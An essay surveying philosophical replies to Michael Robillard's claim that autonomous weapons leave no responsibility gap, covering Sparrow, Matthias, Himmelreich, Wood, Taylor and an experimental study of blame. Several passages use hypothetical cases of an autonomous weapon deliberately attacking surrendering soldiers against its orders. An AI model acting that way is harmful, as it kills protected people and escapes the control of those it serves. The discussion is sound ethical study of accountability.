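# Responses to Michael Robillard's argument that autonomous weapons leave no responsibility gap

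## Robillard's argument against the responsibility gap

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. For about two decades philosophers have argued over whether such weapons are wrong in themselves, apart from the risk that they malfunction or spread. One of the best-known arguments that they are wrong is that when a machine picks the target, perhaps nobody can be held responsible for the death in the way that a soldier can be tried for shooting a prisoner. A responsibility gap is a case in which an autonomous system causes harm and, because of the system's autonomy, no one, human or machine, is morally responsible for it.

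The philosopher Michael Robillard denies that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2017) argued that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent, which is then responsible for what it does, or a human institution in physical form, whose makers and users are responsible. The paper appeared online in June 2017 and in the 2018 volume of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, so later authors often date it 2018. He has restated the argument twice for wider audiences, in an August 2017 post on an Oxford ethics blog that draws heavily on the paper, and in September 2025 on the website of the US Naval Academy's ethics centre.

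### Which kind of responsibility

The supposed responsibility gap is a gap in moral responsibility, in the backward-looking sense of what makes it fair to blame someone or call them to account for something that has happened. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, distinguishes moral responsibility from causal and role responsibility with the story of a scientist who carries a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she is part of the chain of events. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally responsible as well. In either case, she had role responsibility, which covers the duties of her job, such as checking the tube for cracks.

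Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, borrows a distinction between two aspects of moral responsibility, accountability and answerability. Accountability makes blame or praise fitting, while answerability makes it fitting to demand a justification, even where blame is not due. An officer whose guns hit a farmhouse by mistake may owe the survivors an explanation, and perhaps an apology, without deserving blame. Robillard does not separate the two in either post, so when he writes that responsibility falls back on people, he could mean that they deserve blame or only that they owe an explanation.

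### The gap in Matthias and Sparrow

The phrase "responsibility gap" entered the debate in 2004, when Andreas Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who is responsible for machines that learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives. This principle works well enough for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible while the machine behaves as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. No one is responsible for some accidents, and society bears the cost. For example, a NASA technician might lose a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay.

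Matthias then supposes that the vehicle records what each stretch of terrain looks like and how hard it was to cross, steers by that record, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias considers such errors unavoidable, because a machine that learns by trial and error in use has to make some, and its builder has to permit them. He concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility fairly. Most of his cases are civilian, such as an adaptive elevator that leaves an executive waiting.

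In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) turns this kind of worry into an argument against a class of weapons. He imagines an airborne AWS that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine acts for reasons, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

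Sparrow's first premise is that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Without that, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. He allows for exceptions, since accidents happen in every war, but he condemns any weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

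The remaining premises rule out the candidates for responsibility. Programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer of the system's limits, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

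The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility. Armed forces prefer this answer and treat an AWS much as they treat artillery, where whoever gives the order to fire accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow agrees that the comparison holds for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But if a machine, unlike a shell, really does choose its target, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and past some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer.

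The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold something morally responsible is to regard it as deserving punishment when it does wrong, and that only something able to suffer can be punished. Its suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe it recompense if we punished it by mistake. He thought no existing or foreseeable weapon came close to meeting this condition. We could still decree that the officer takes the blame, but Sparrow thinks this would merely replace an injustice to the dead with an injustice to the officer.

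Sparrow sees that this argument is odd, since it holds that the humans are not responsible because the machine is too autonomous, and that the machine is not responsible because it is not autonomous enough. He uses child soldiers to show that both can be true. A child sent into battle makes decisions that the commander does not control, but does not understand them well enough to be responsible for them. Sparrow infers that there is a region, fuzzy at both ends, between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. Responsibility for anything below this region lies with whoever put it in place, while anything above it is responsible for itself and has moral claims on us. He expects robot weapons to fall within the region for the foreseeable future.

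### Robillard's reply in six steps

Robillard thinks that the region in between is empty. According to the abstract of his paper, Sparrow relies on an incoherent picture, in which a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not morally responsible for those same decisions. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, lays out the alternative in six steps, here slightly condensed:

1. An AWS either is an actual autonomous agent and decision-maker or is not.
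2. If it is, it bears the responsibility for its own targeting decisions.
3. If it is, it also has rights, or at least interests that call for moral concern.
4. If it is not, responsibility falls back on its designers, implementers and users, as in any other collective action problem, and the weapon has no rights or interests.
5. These two options exhaust the places where responsibility could lie.
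6. Therefore there is no responsibility gap.

Robillard calls this a disjunctive syllogism, but strictly it is a dilemma, since he eliminates neither option and both lead to the same conclusion. He therefore does not need to settle what machines are. In his Oxford post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he says he is happy to concede that learning algorithms might one day make a weapon's decisions truly its own. By his argument, there would still be no responsibility gap if they did.

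A genuine agent, as he defines it there, can guide its actions by moral reasons and its beliefs by epistemic ones, can bear moral responsibility, and can have rights or interests. If an AWS met that standard, it would share responsibility with the humans in the causal chain, in proportion to its autonomy. It would also have claims against us, so switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong. Sparrow had reached nearly the same conclusion ten years earlier, writing that machines fit for punishment would have become our soldiers and that we should care about their deaths.

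Robillard favours the other option, and in 2025 he extends it to AI of every kind. On this view, an AWS is a set of human decision procedures that happens to run as software. He holds that it makes no moral difference whether the procedures are carried out by a computer or by an office building full of workers. When the workers cause harm, we ask what each person knew or should have known about the harm they were contributing to, and how far they could have acted otherwise. He wants us to ask the same about the people behind a weapon.

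Robillard admits that what the weapon does may match nobody's intentions, but he attributes this to the blind spots of any large joint undertaking, not to the machine's autonomy. Philosophers usually call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an outcome to which many people contributed. The Cambridge chapter illustrates it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it is hard to say how much responsibility each one bore. To divide responsibility, Robillard suggests borrowing from tort law, including strict liability, though he expects the results to be imperfect. Strict liability is an awkward choice because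 it makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, so it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

### The exception for accidents

Robillard allows one case in which nobody is responsible. In the Oxford post, he writes that Sparrow's claim that neither programmers nor commanders can be responsible is either false or "true but vacuous". It is false if somebody knew or should have known of the danger, and vacuous if the harm was an accident that no rational agent could have foreseen. He accepts that such an accident leaves a gap between causal and moral responsibility, but considers it harmless and no different from the gap left by any unforeseeable equipment failure on a battlefield. In 2025 he repeats that such accidents happen and are not unique to AWS. He therefore concludes only that autonomy adds no new cases in which nobody is responsible.

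Matthias and Sparrow also accept that there are ordinary accidents, but they disagree with Robillard about whether a learning machine's errors are among them. If errors are a normal by-product of how the machine works, as Matthias says, then their general kind is foreseeable even when the particular error is not. That could be a reason to blame whoever deployed the machine, or a sign that Robillard's exception might cover a great many harms. Robillard does not say in either post how often he expects the exception to apply.

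### A second target, and a warning

The paper also replies to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reports that the three thought earlier objections to AWS were too contingent and offered two of their own. The first is that no one can reduce moral reasoning to a code of rules, and the second is that an AWS cannot act for the right reasons even if it makes moral decisions as well as a human does. In his abstract, Robillard objects that they, like Sparrow, treat the weapon as a decision-maker and then deny it what decision-makers have. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short later paper, also concludes that their argument from right reasons is unsound.

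Robillard adds that talk of gaps is morally dangerous. If designers, programmers and commanders come to see a weapon's actions as cut off from their own decisions, they will feel "off the hook" and stop asking what they or their colleagues did wrong. He wants them to have the habits of diligence that we expect in law or medicine, and he thinks phrases such as "out of the loop" and "fully autonomous" discourage those habits. The worry is reasonable, but he offers no evidence in the posts that the vocabulary has this effect. Even if it does, that would not show that gaps do not exist. Sparrow believes in gaps, but he wants nobody to deploy the weapons, so his view does not excuse the people who do.

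### Where the argument is open to attack

PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, lists 22 entries that cite Robillard's paper, or about 19 works, not counting repeats and a correction notice. The latest dated entry is from 2024. Writers who cite him, and others who reach his questions by different routes, challenge two steps in his argument.

Robillard claims that nothing lies between agent and non-agent. Step 1 of the 2025 version is true of anything, since everything either is an agent or is not. Step 2 also holds, because Robillard's definition of an agent includes the capacity for responsibility. But that definition is demanding, so "not an agent" covers everything from a landmine to Sparrow's child soldier. The abstract makes the stronger claim that whatever is not a genuine agent is a human institution in physical form, which logic alone does not establish. Robillard does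 not discuss child soldiers in either post. Himmelreich assumes that an AWS can form beliefs, decide and act without being capable of moral responsibility, and he credits Robillard with noticing how widely other writers share that assumption.

The other is step 4, the claim that responsibility returns to people if there is no agent in the machine. A critic can agree that the weapon is not an agent and still doubt that any designer or officer knew or controlled enough to deserve the blame.

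## Can a machine make decisions without being responsible for them?

Sparrow's argument depends on the idea that a machine can make its own decisions without being responsible for them. Robillard calls that idea incoherent. If he is right, Sparrow's argument fails regardless of what the officer or the programmer knew. If he is wrong, something can exist between a tool and a moral agent, and an autonomous weapon system may be an example.

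### Merely minimal agents

Himmelreich uses the term "merely minimal agents" for things that can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for what they do. His examples are autonomous weapons, computer programs and organised groups. He uses "decide" in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red, and he expects this way of talking to become more plausible as AI improves. Some philosophers think that a belief is a state that plays a certain role in guiding behaviour, and a machine could have such states. Others think that if it is efficient to describe a machine as having beliefs and intentions, it has them.

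Himmelreich knew of no definition of a responsibility gap that gave necessary and sufficient conditions, so he offered one for an important kind of gap. Such a gap exists if and only if:

1. a merely minimal agent does something;
2. no one is responsible for it; and
3. a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

Condition 1 excludes floods and landslides, which kill people without anything having decided to. Condition 3 explains why responsibility seems to be missing. In Himmelreich's example, a drone with orders to engage legitimate targets kills surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for such targets. A human who made that decision would probably be responsible for the deaths, so there is a gap if nobody is responsible when the drone makes it.

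On this definition, the disagreement over accidents is partly about words. Suppose the drone misreads a white flag that any human pilot would have recognised, an error nobody could have foreseen. Robillard would call this an accident, while under Himmelreich's conditions it is a responsibility gap, but both descriptions imply that no one is responsible. The remaining dispute is over whether the machine's autonomy makes the case any worse than one in which a gun jams.

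Himmelreich takes it as a "basic assumption", without arguing for it, that AWS are merely minimal agents. He credits Robillard in one footnote with noticing how common this assumption is, and in another lists him among those who think responsibility might be shared, but he does not answer the charge that the assumption is incoherent. He does not need to, because he wants to show that the argument for gaps fails even if the assumption is true, on the ground that a commander controls the risk of harm. He therefore sides with Robillard against Sparrow while accepting an assumption that Robillard rejects.

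### Two meanings of "agent"

CITP's *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, describes an agent as anything that changes its environment, including a chemical agent. It describes a moral agent as one that society holds responsible for the changes it makes. Himmelreich's minimal agents do more than a chemical does, but they are not moral agents.

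In the 2017 version of his argument, Robillard wrote that an AWS either is or is not an agent "in the morally relevant sense". In the 2025 version, he wrote of an "actual autonomous agent and decision-maker". The argument's weak point depends on which he means.

If "agent" means moral agent, Robillard's first two steps hold, but a merely minimal agent then counts as a non-agent, and Sparrow can accept that AWS are non-agents in this sense. He needs only the claim that the machine's choices come between the officer's order and the deaths. No definition of "agent" settles whether a choice by something that cannot be responsible can cancel the responsibility of the people behind it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) concludes that if AI is not an agent, the responsibility gap is "considerably diminished", but to blame the officer it has to add that he chose to activate the weapon and could foresee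 that it might make errors.

If "agent" instead means anything that makes decisions, then minimal agents are agents, and it is no longer true by definition that an agent is responsible for what it decides. Robillard says that the machine would be responsible "precisely in virtue of" being a decision-maker, which restates the claim without defending it. In his New York Times opinion piece *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), he writes that landmines "select" their targets, putting the verb in quotation marks, presumably because he thinks that a mine does not really select anything. To use this second meaning, he would need to explain what makes a selection real and why only things that can be blamed can make one.

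### A trained dog and a company

Suppose a police dog chasing a burglar mistakes a neighbour for its target and bites her. It is natural to say that the dog chose the wrong person, but we would not hold it responsible for the bite. In the everyday sense of "decide", then, something can decide without being responsible.

The dog example also separates responsibility from having rights or interests, which Robillard keeps together. His genuine agent has both, while his non-agent weapon has neither. A dog has interests because it can suffer, but it has no responsibility. It also isn't a human institution in physical form. Robillard could fairly reply that he is classifying weapons, not animals, and that everything in a weapon's software comes from people. But then his case against a middle ground depends on a claim about how people make weapons, which critics who think machine learning changes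 that process can dispute.

The way we assign blame for a dog bite, though, supports Robillard. We ask whether the handler trained the dog properly and kept it under control, and if he did, we call the bite an accident. In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), the philosopher Sebastian Köhler finds it natural to describe military drones as agents that act and decide on their own. But he compares responsibility for them to responsibility for police dogs and racehorses, and sees no moral problem when everyone took due care.

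Himmelreich admits in a footnote that his definition seems to apply to animals. If a bear kills a hiker, a minimal agent has acted, no one is responsible, and a human who did the same would have been responsible. This meets all three conditions, yet hardly anyone regards a bear attack as a moral problem of the kind Sparrow describes. Himmelreich says this raises the question of why, if at all, gaps are morally problematic, and he merely assumes for the sake of argument that they are in the case of AWS. A defender of Sparrow could answer that nobody sends the bear. That difference is real, but it implies that the wrong lies in sending the weapon, and people can be held responsible for that.

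A company is a harder case. Suppose its three directors will open a ferry route only if a majority thinks it safe and a majority thinks it profitable. The first director thinks it is both, the second thinks it safe but unprofitable, and the third thinks it profitable but unsafe. Each question gets two votes out of three, so the company opens the route, although only one director believes it meets both tests. It makes sense to say that the company decided this, and the decision does not simply repeat what most of its directors thought.

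Himmelreich treats groups as minimal agents but notes that some philosophers think certain groups can be responsible. If those philosophers are right, a company can be responsible even though few people would think that dissolving it wrongs the company itself. This would be another case in which two things Robillard links occur separately, because the company would have responsibility without morally important interests. If Himmelreich is right that groups can produce responsibility gaps too, Robillard's comparison of a weapon to an office full of workers is less reassuring than it looks. Robillard would then have to show that institutions leave no gaps before he could use them to show that weapons leave none.

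### What a thin decision could do

Robillard's best reply is to reject the in-between category. In 2025 he listed "quasi-agents" and "quasi-decisions" among the terms that discourage designers and programmers from taking responsibility. He does not develop the point there, but his view suggests a challenge to Sparrow. When a soldier disobeys an order and shoots a prisoner, the officer may escape blame because somebody else made the decision. When a car "decides" to brake, nobody else has made a decision in that sense. Sparrow would have to explain why an AWS's decision should excuse the officer if it decides only as the car does, and why we should not blame the machine if it decides as the soldier does. He seems to need a decision that is enough like the soldier's to excuse the officer, but not enough like it to make the weapon blameworthy.

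Sparrow's child soldiers are the obvious counterexample, since children make real choices but are not fully responsible for them. But Robillard can also use the example. Most people would blame a commander more for arming a child than for arming an adult, because the child cannot carry the responsibility. When the person or thing acting cannot be blamed, that can be a reason to look harder at whoever sent it.

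The opinion piece turns Robillard's comparison with an office building into a thought experiment in which an army carries out, step by step, the same procedure as a weapon's software. On Robillard's view, the software cannot introduce a decision-maker that the group lacks. But the comparison omits that any member of the group might notice a white flag and refuse to go on, and could be held to account for failing to. When software carries out the procedure, nobody fills those roles, so fewer people can be blamed, although the designers and users remain.

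Robillard's challenge also works better against Sparrow than against Matthias. Sparrow describes a weapon that chooses, so Robillard can question what that choosing consists of. Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose behaviour its makers and users can neither predict nor control. Even if the weapon is a mere mechanism, the officer can still say that he had no way of knowing what it would do.

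### A reply from two of his targets

Writers who deny that there are gaps tend to compare an AWS to a conventional weapon and treat its decisions as human decisions carried out later. Those who believe in gaps tend to compare it to a soldier, because an AWS has some discretion in how it reaches its goal. Some reject both comparisons and hold that an AWS is more than a tool, since nobody fixes all its steps in advance, but is not a moral agent. In the Oxford post, Robillard dismissed such a combination as a "weird moral chimera".

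Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers whose earlier paper Robillard criticized, make a new argument with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to enemies who can understand the value of a human life. A machine cannot understand this, so they conclude that an officer who sends one to kill wrongs its targets, even if it selects only people whom a human soldier could rightly have attacked. They say the same of an army of trained dogs.

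They cite Robillard twice. One note only refers readers to him where they say critics have struggled to explain what is special about death by AWS. In the other, they summarise him as arguing that an AWS follows conditional orders that people programmed in advance, so its designers are responsible for the deaths. They reply that establishing whether machine learning could produce genuinely autonomous decisions would take a complicated discussion, which they do not attempt. Their main answer is that soldiers have a reciprocal moral relationship with whoever decides to use a weapon, not with whoever designed it. Otherwise, they say, soldiers could permissibly kill an elderly, retired engineer who had worked on an enemy aircraft thirty years earlier. This misses Robillard's point about responsibility. We can blame an engineer for a death without thinking that anyone may shoot him, and Robillard's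 list of responsible people includes users as well as designers.

Skerker and colleagues come closer to answering Robillard in a different passage, which does not mention him. An anonymous referee had put a dilemma to them. If an AWS cannot follow the moral rules of war, it is only a means by which a person kills. If it can, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the first half and deny the second. They distinguish three ways in which soldiers break the rules. A soldier may get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a camera for a gun. He may judge correctly but react too slowly or miss. Or he may know the facts but make a moral mistake by weighing them badly. A machine that made far fewer mistakes of fact and execution could follow the rules as well as soldiers do without any moral understanding.

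This is a good reason not to infer moral agency from good behaviour. But it does not show that such a machine "targets" people in a sense that a guided missile does not, which Robillard would want explained. Even if the machine does, the view gives Sparrow little help. Skerker and colleagues accept a machine of intermediate status and still find a human to blame, since they write that a wounded soldier can rationally resent the enemy officer who deployed the AWS.

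### Whom people blame

Sparrow thought that people typically baulk at holding a robot morally responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of his case. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after checks on attention, reading time and native language (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Each participant read one of two versions, chosen at random, of a story in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible.

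People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan.

The general received more blame for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations in the three countries. Kneer and Christen nevertheless say that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines. A different comparison supports this claim, since the general who sent the AI got less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. When they averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the AI and human versions.

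None of this settles who is responsible. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the urge to punish someone after a robot causes harm does not justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. Likewise, the urge to blame the machine does not justify blaming it. After reading that the AI made its own decisions, the participants held it partly responsible for them, roughly as we would expect from Robillard's second step. But as Kneer and Christen acknowledge, the participants may have misunderstood what such a system is.

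The results give mixed support to Robillard's warning that talk of responsibility gaps lets people escape responsibility. He worries in the opinion piece about placing responsibility on "sophisticated tools", and many participants did so. Yet they also blamed the general more. The study included no questions about programmers, and it measured the judgments of onlookers, whereas Robillard is mainly concerned with how designers and officers see themselves. It also did not vary the vocabulary, since everyone who read about the AI read the same description.

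*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people shift responsibility onto the human members of a human-AI team because they see the AI as more constrained and less autonomous. If so, calling a weapon "fully autonomous" could shift some of the blame back to the machine. An experiment could test this by giving people the same story with and without the phrase.

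## If the weapon is not an agent, are people always responsible?

Robillard argues that an autonomous weapon is not an agent, so responsibility falls on the people behind it. Matthias and Sparrow would reply that these people may not have had enough control over the harm to be responsible for it. Himmelreich gives the most detailed answer to that reply. He grants that responsibility requires control, then asks what a commander controls.

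### Control over a risk

On Himmelreich's definition, an officer controls whether something happens if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave it, the thing would happen in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the thing would not happen in any of them.

He offers this as only one way of having control. Suppose an officer orders a reliable AWS to bomb a certain compound at noon, and it does. It would not have done so without her order, so she controls whether it bombs the compound. Now suppose she instead orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and has no further contact with it. It finds a target and bombs it. Given the same order in a similar situation, it might have bombed something else or nothing, so she does not control whether it bombs this target.

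Himmelreich calls the bombing of this target a particular outcome. The officer instead controls a probabilistic outcome, namely that the weapon is on patrol and may bomb something. It can do so only if she gives the order.

Suppose each mission carries an independent 2% chance of a wrongful strike. The chance that a hundred missions all go well is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is about 87%. Nobody can say in advance which mission will go wrong, but an officer who orders all hundred controls whether there is any risk, since without the missions there would be none.

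This kind of control may seem too easy to have. The weapon will always bomb either something or nothing, so the officer controls little more than whether to deploy it. Sparrow's officer controls that too, and Sparrow thinks it is not enough. Himmelreich therefore needs a reason to think it is enough, and he gives two examples.

In the first, Random Killing, a killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. Victim 1 dies. The killer controlled whether one of the two would die but not which one, yet he is obviously responsible.

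The killer had bad intentions, though, and the officer may have had good ones, so Himmelreich adds another case, Failed Rescue. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will die without help. Everyone knows the attempt is risky, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander wanted the opposite, but we can still ask him to justify taking the risk. Whether he also deserves blame depends on such things as the evidence he had and the duties of his job, and he does deserve it if he was negligent or reckless.

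Neither example is quite like using an AWS. The killer knows that someone will die, while the officer knows only that someone might. The climber stood to gain from the rescue, but surrendering soldiers gain nothing from the patrol that kills them. These differences affect how easily the risk can be justified, but whoever imposes it still has to justify it.

### What the officer is responsible for

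Himmelreich accepts a surprising consequence of his view: the officer is responsible for taking the risk but not for the bombing itself. He points out that three claims cannot all be true: that she did not control this bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for this bombing. He gives up the third. Other philosophers would keep it and deny that responsibility always requires control. Some of them hold that we can be responsible for things we do not control if they trace back to something we did control. For instance, a drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Robillard does not say in either post which claim he would give up.

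Suppose a hundred officers each order one mission with a 2% risk of ending in a massacre, and one mission does. As far as control goes, all hundred are responsible for the same thing. Himmelreich says in a footnote that he is not claiming that outcomes affect how responsible someone is. If a survivor asks who is responsible for this attack, the answer Himmelreich can give applies equally to the 99 officers whose missions went well.

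Responsibility also seems to require foresight. Himmelreich thinks a commander would usually have enough, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, and armed forces would test an AWS and tell commanders how often it fails. He says this also holds if the machine goes rogue and deliberately attacks people who have surrendered, since that is another risk of sending it. He does not consider this argument conclusive. Control is only part of what makes someone responsible, and he leaves open when a commander is blameworthy as well as answerable.

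Robillard asks what people knew or should have known and whether they could have done otherwise, but he does not explain how these questions apply to an officer who could neither predict nor prevent a particular strike. Himmelreich mentions Robillard only in two footnotes, but his account suggests that the officer could have done otherwise by declining to take the risk.

The account helps Robillard less where many people are involved. Himmelreich considers only commanders who can choose not to deploy the weapon, and he assumes, as an idealisation, that no two people control the same thing. Suppose the officer's deputy would have launched the weapon if she had refused. Then the risk did not depend on her order, so she does not meet his definition of control. She might still have control in some other sense, but Himmelreich does not say what that would be.

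### When many people contribute

Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, accepts that individuals are sometimes responsible for what an AWS does but denies that they always are. He proposes assigning responsibility to group agents within the military-industrial complex (roughly, the armed forces and the companies that supply them) and to the complex as a whole. He thinks this may close the responsibility gap, or at least reduce the problems it causes.

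Robillard and Taylor both think of an AWS in terms of institutions, but they disagree about who bears the responsibility. Robillard writes that it falls on "the persons within the causal chain". Taylor turns to groups because he thinks that sometimes none of those persons is responsible. He therefore concedes a gap in individual responsibility, which Robillard denies. Taylor's abstract does not mention Robillard, so this disagreement is an implication of his view and not a criticism he makes.

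Suppose a manufacturer tests a weapon's sensors in the desert, an air force buys it after checking the results, and a squadron sends it out in snow, where it cannot tell soldiers from shepherds. Everyone did their own job properly, but nobody had the job of checking whether the weapon worked in snow. Taylor could say that the air force is at fault even if none of its members is. Robillard would presumably look for whoever should have noticed that nobody had been given that job. Most real organisations probably have such a person, but Robillard needs one in every case, unless he is willing to call the deaths an accident.

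This is a version of the problem of many hands. Sometimes the problem is only practical, because somebody is at fault but investigators cannot find out who. A reader who commented on Robillard's Oxford post suggested that even if there is no gap in principle, there may be one in practice because the chain of people behind the weapon is so long. The problem is harder when we know exactly what everyone did and the group still seems responsible in a way that none of its members is. When Robillard blames the blind spots of joint undertakings, he could mean either problem. It helps his argument that a programmer's guilt does not make the officer less guilty, since responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves.

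*Uncovering the gap* (2025) makes an argument much like Robillard's and concludes that we should either reduce the responsibility gap for AI to the problem of many hands or accept that groups can be responsible. But the number of people involved cannot fully explain the gap. An inventor might design, train and launch an AWS entirely on her own, and it might then learn something she could not have anticipated and kill a prisoner. Matthias would still say that nobody is responsible, even though only one person was involved. Robillard would have to say either that she should have foreseen the killing or that it was an accident, and his comparison with an office building does not help him choose.

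Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, avoids that choice by moving away from direct moral responsibility. He would assign responsibilities to the agents in the system according to what is effective and fair. This might make armed forces more careful, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's question of who deserves blame, because people can be given responsibility when it is useful even if they don't deserve blame.

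### Responsibility for deployment

In his later paper, *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, Taylor is less hopeful about groups. He concludes that collective responsibility will be of limited use in filling the gap, because existing accounts of it either do not fit the case or fit it without solving the problems the gap causes.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks this debate needs a clearer view of how armed forces work. In a short reply to Taylor, Wood (2024) argued that in almost all cases one or more humans are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. This is nearly Robillard's conclusion, but Wood allows for rare exceptions.

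Wood had already sided with Robillard in an earlier paper, *The Problem with Killer Robots*. He wrote that there were "compelling counterarguments" to the objection that nobody could rightly determine whom to hold accountable for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. He cited Robillard and one other paper, but did not say what he found compelling in them. He still argued that these weapons should not kill, because if they are as capable as their supporters say, they do not need to.

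In his 2023 taxonomy of AWS and responsibility gaps, Wood warns against generalising about weapons that differ so much in their technology. His more recent paper, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), shows why the details matter, using the example of an anti-tank AWS that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out only at night, when few farmers are on their vehicles. Wood says that if it hits a bulldozer anyway, the user was still in control of the weapon. He compares the user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, and who controls the grenade but not whether a civilian is inside.

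So far Wood agrees with Himmelreich, but he also writes that the people who deploy such systems remain "authors of all outcomes" they bring about. This follows from their control over the weapon only if people can be responsible for outcomes they do not control, which Himmelreich rejects.

Wood also assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field. He thinks nobody should deploy weapons that do, in all likelihood. Matthias's Mars vehicle learned in use, so Wood's argument does not cover the kind of machine that started the debate. We could still blame an officer for sending out a weapon when no one could vouch for what it would learn. But if she had good reason to trust it, we return to the question about the inventor.

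Wood does not think having a human approve each attack solves the problem. Some AI systems only recommend targets, but their users may come to trust them more than their own judgment and defer to them. In that case, he says, the users have no meaningful control. An officer who carefully plans the mission of an AWS she cannot call back may therefore have more control than one who routinely approves a computer's suggestions. By Robillard's standard, the officer who defers could still be responsible, because she could have checked the suggestions.

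### Does it have to be the user?

Defenders of the gap can object that much of this does not address their claim, which is that whoever used the weapon is not individually responsible for the harm it did. A programmer may be responsible for a bad design, but that is a different responsibility. When a soldier shoots someone with a rifle, the manufacturer's responsibility for making the rifle safe does not replace the soldier's responsibility for firing it.

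This objection works best against philosophers who deny the gap on the grounds that we can always hold responsible anyone who contributed even slightly to the harm. It applies to Robillard only in part, because he holds users responsible too. But he also thinks it is enough for anyone in the chain to be responsible. If only a programmer was at fault, nobody is responsible as a user, and Robillard offers no substitute for that responsibility.

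Robillard could reply that he does not need a responsible user. Sparrow requires only that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and a guilty programmer would meet that requirement. The line between makers and users is also less clear for an AWS than for a rifle, because developers make some of the decisions about targets that soldiers used to make. The objection is more of a problem for Himmelreich, who does hold a user responsible, but for a risk and not for the deaths.

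Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate over gaps repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially about how much reactive attitudes matter. These are feelings, such as resentment and gratitude, that we have towards people because of how they treat us. Whether a widow can resent the officer for her husband's death or only for risking his life matters a great deal if being responsible means being someone others can fittingly resent, but much less if it means owing her an explanation.

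### Telling an accident from a gap

When nobody in the chain is at fault, Robillard calls the harm an accident. This is convincing only if we have a way to recognise an accident other than finding nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015) offer one in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*.

Simpson and Müller agree with Robillard that people are responsible for what killer robots do, but disagree with his view that nothing lies between a tool and a full agent. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that nobody was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, but nobody had sent the boys to kill. Someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is negligent, and therefore responsible for what happens. They think the same is true of people who arm children or deploy nearly autonomous robots.

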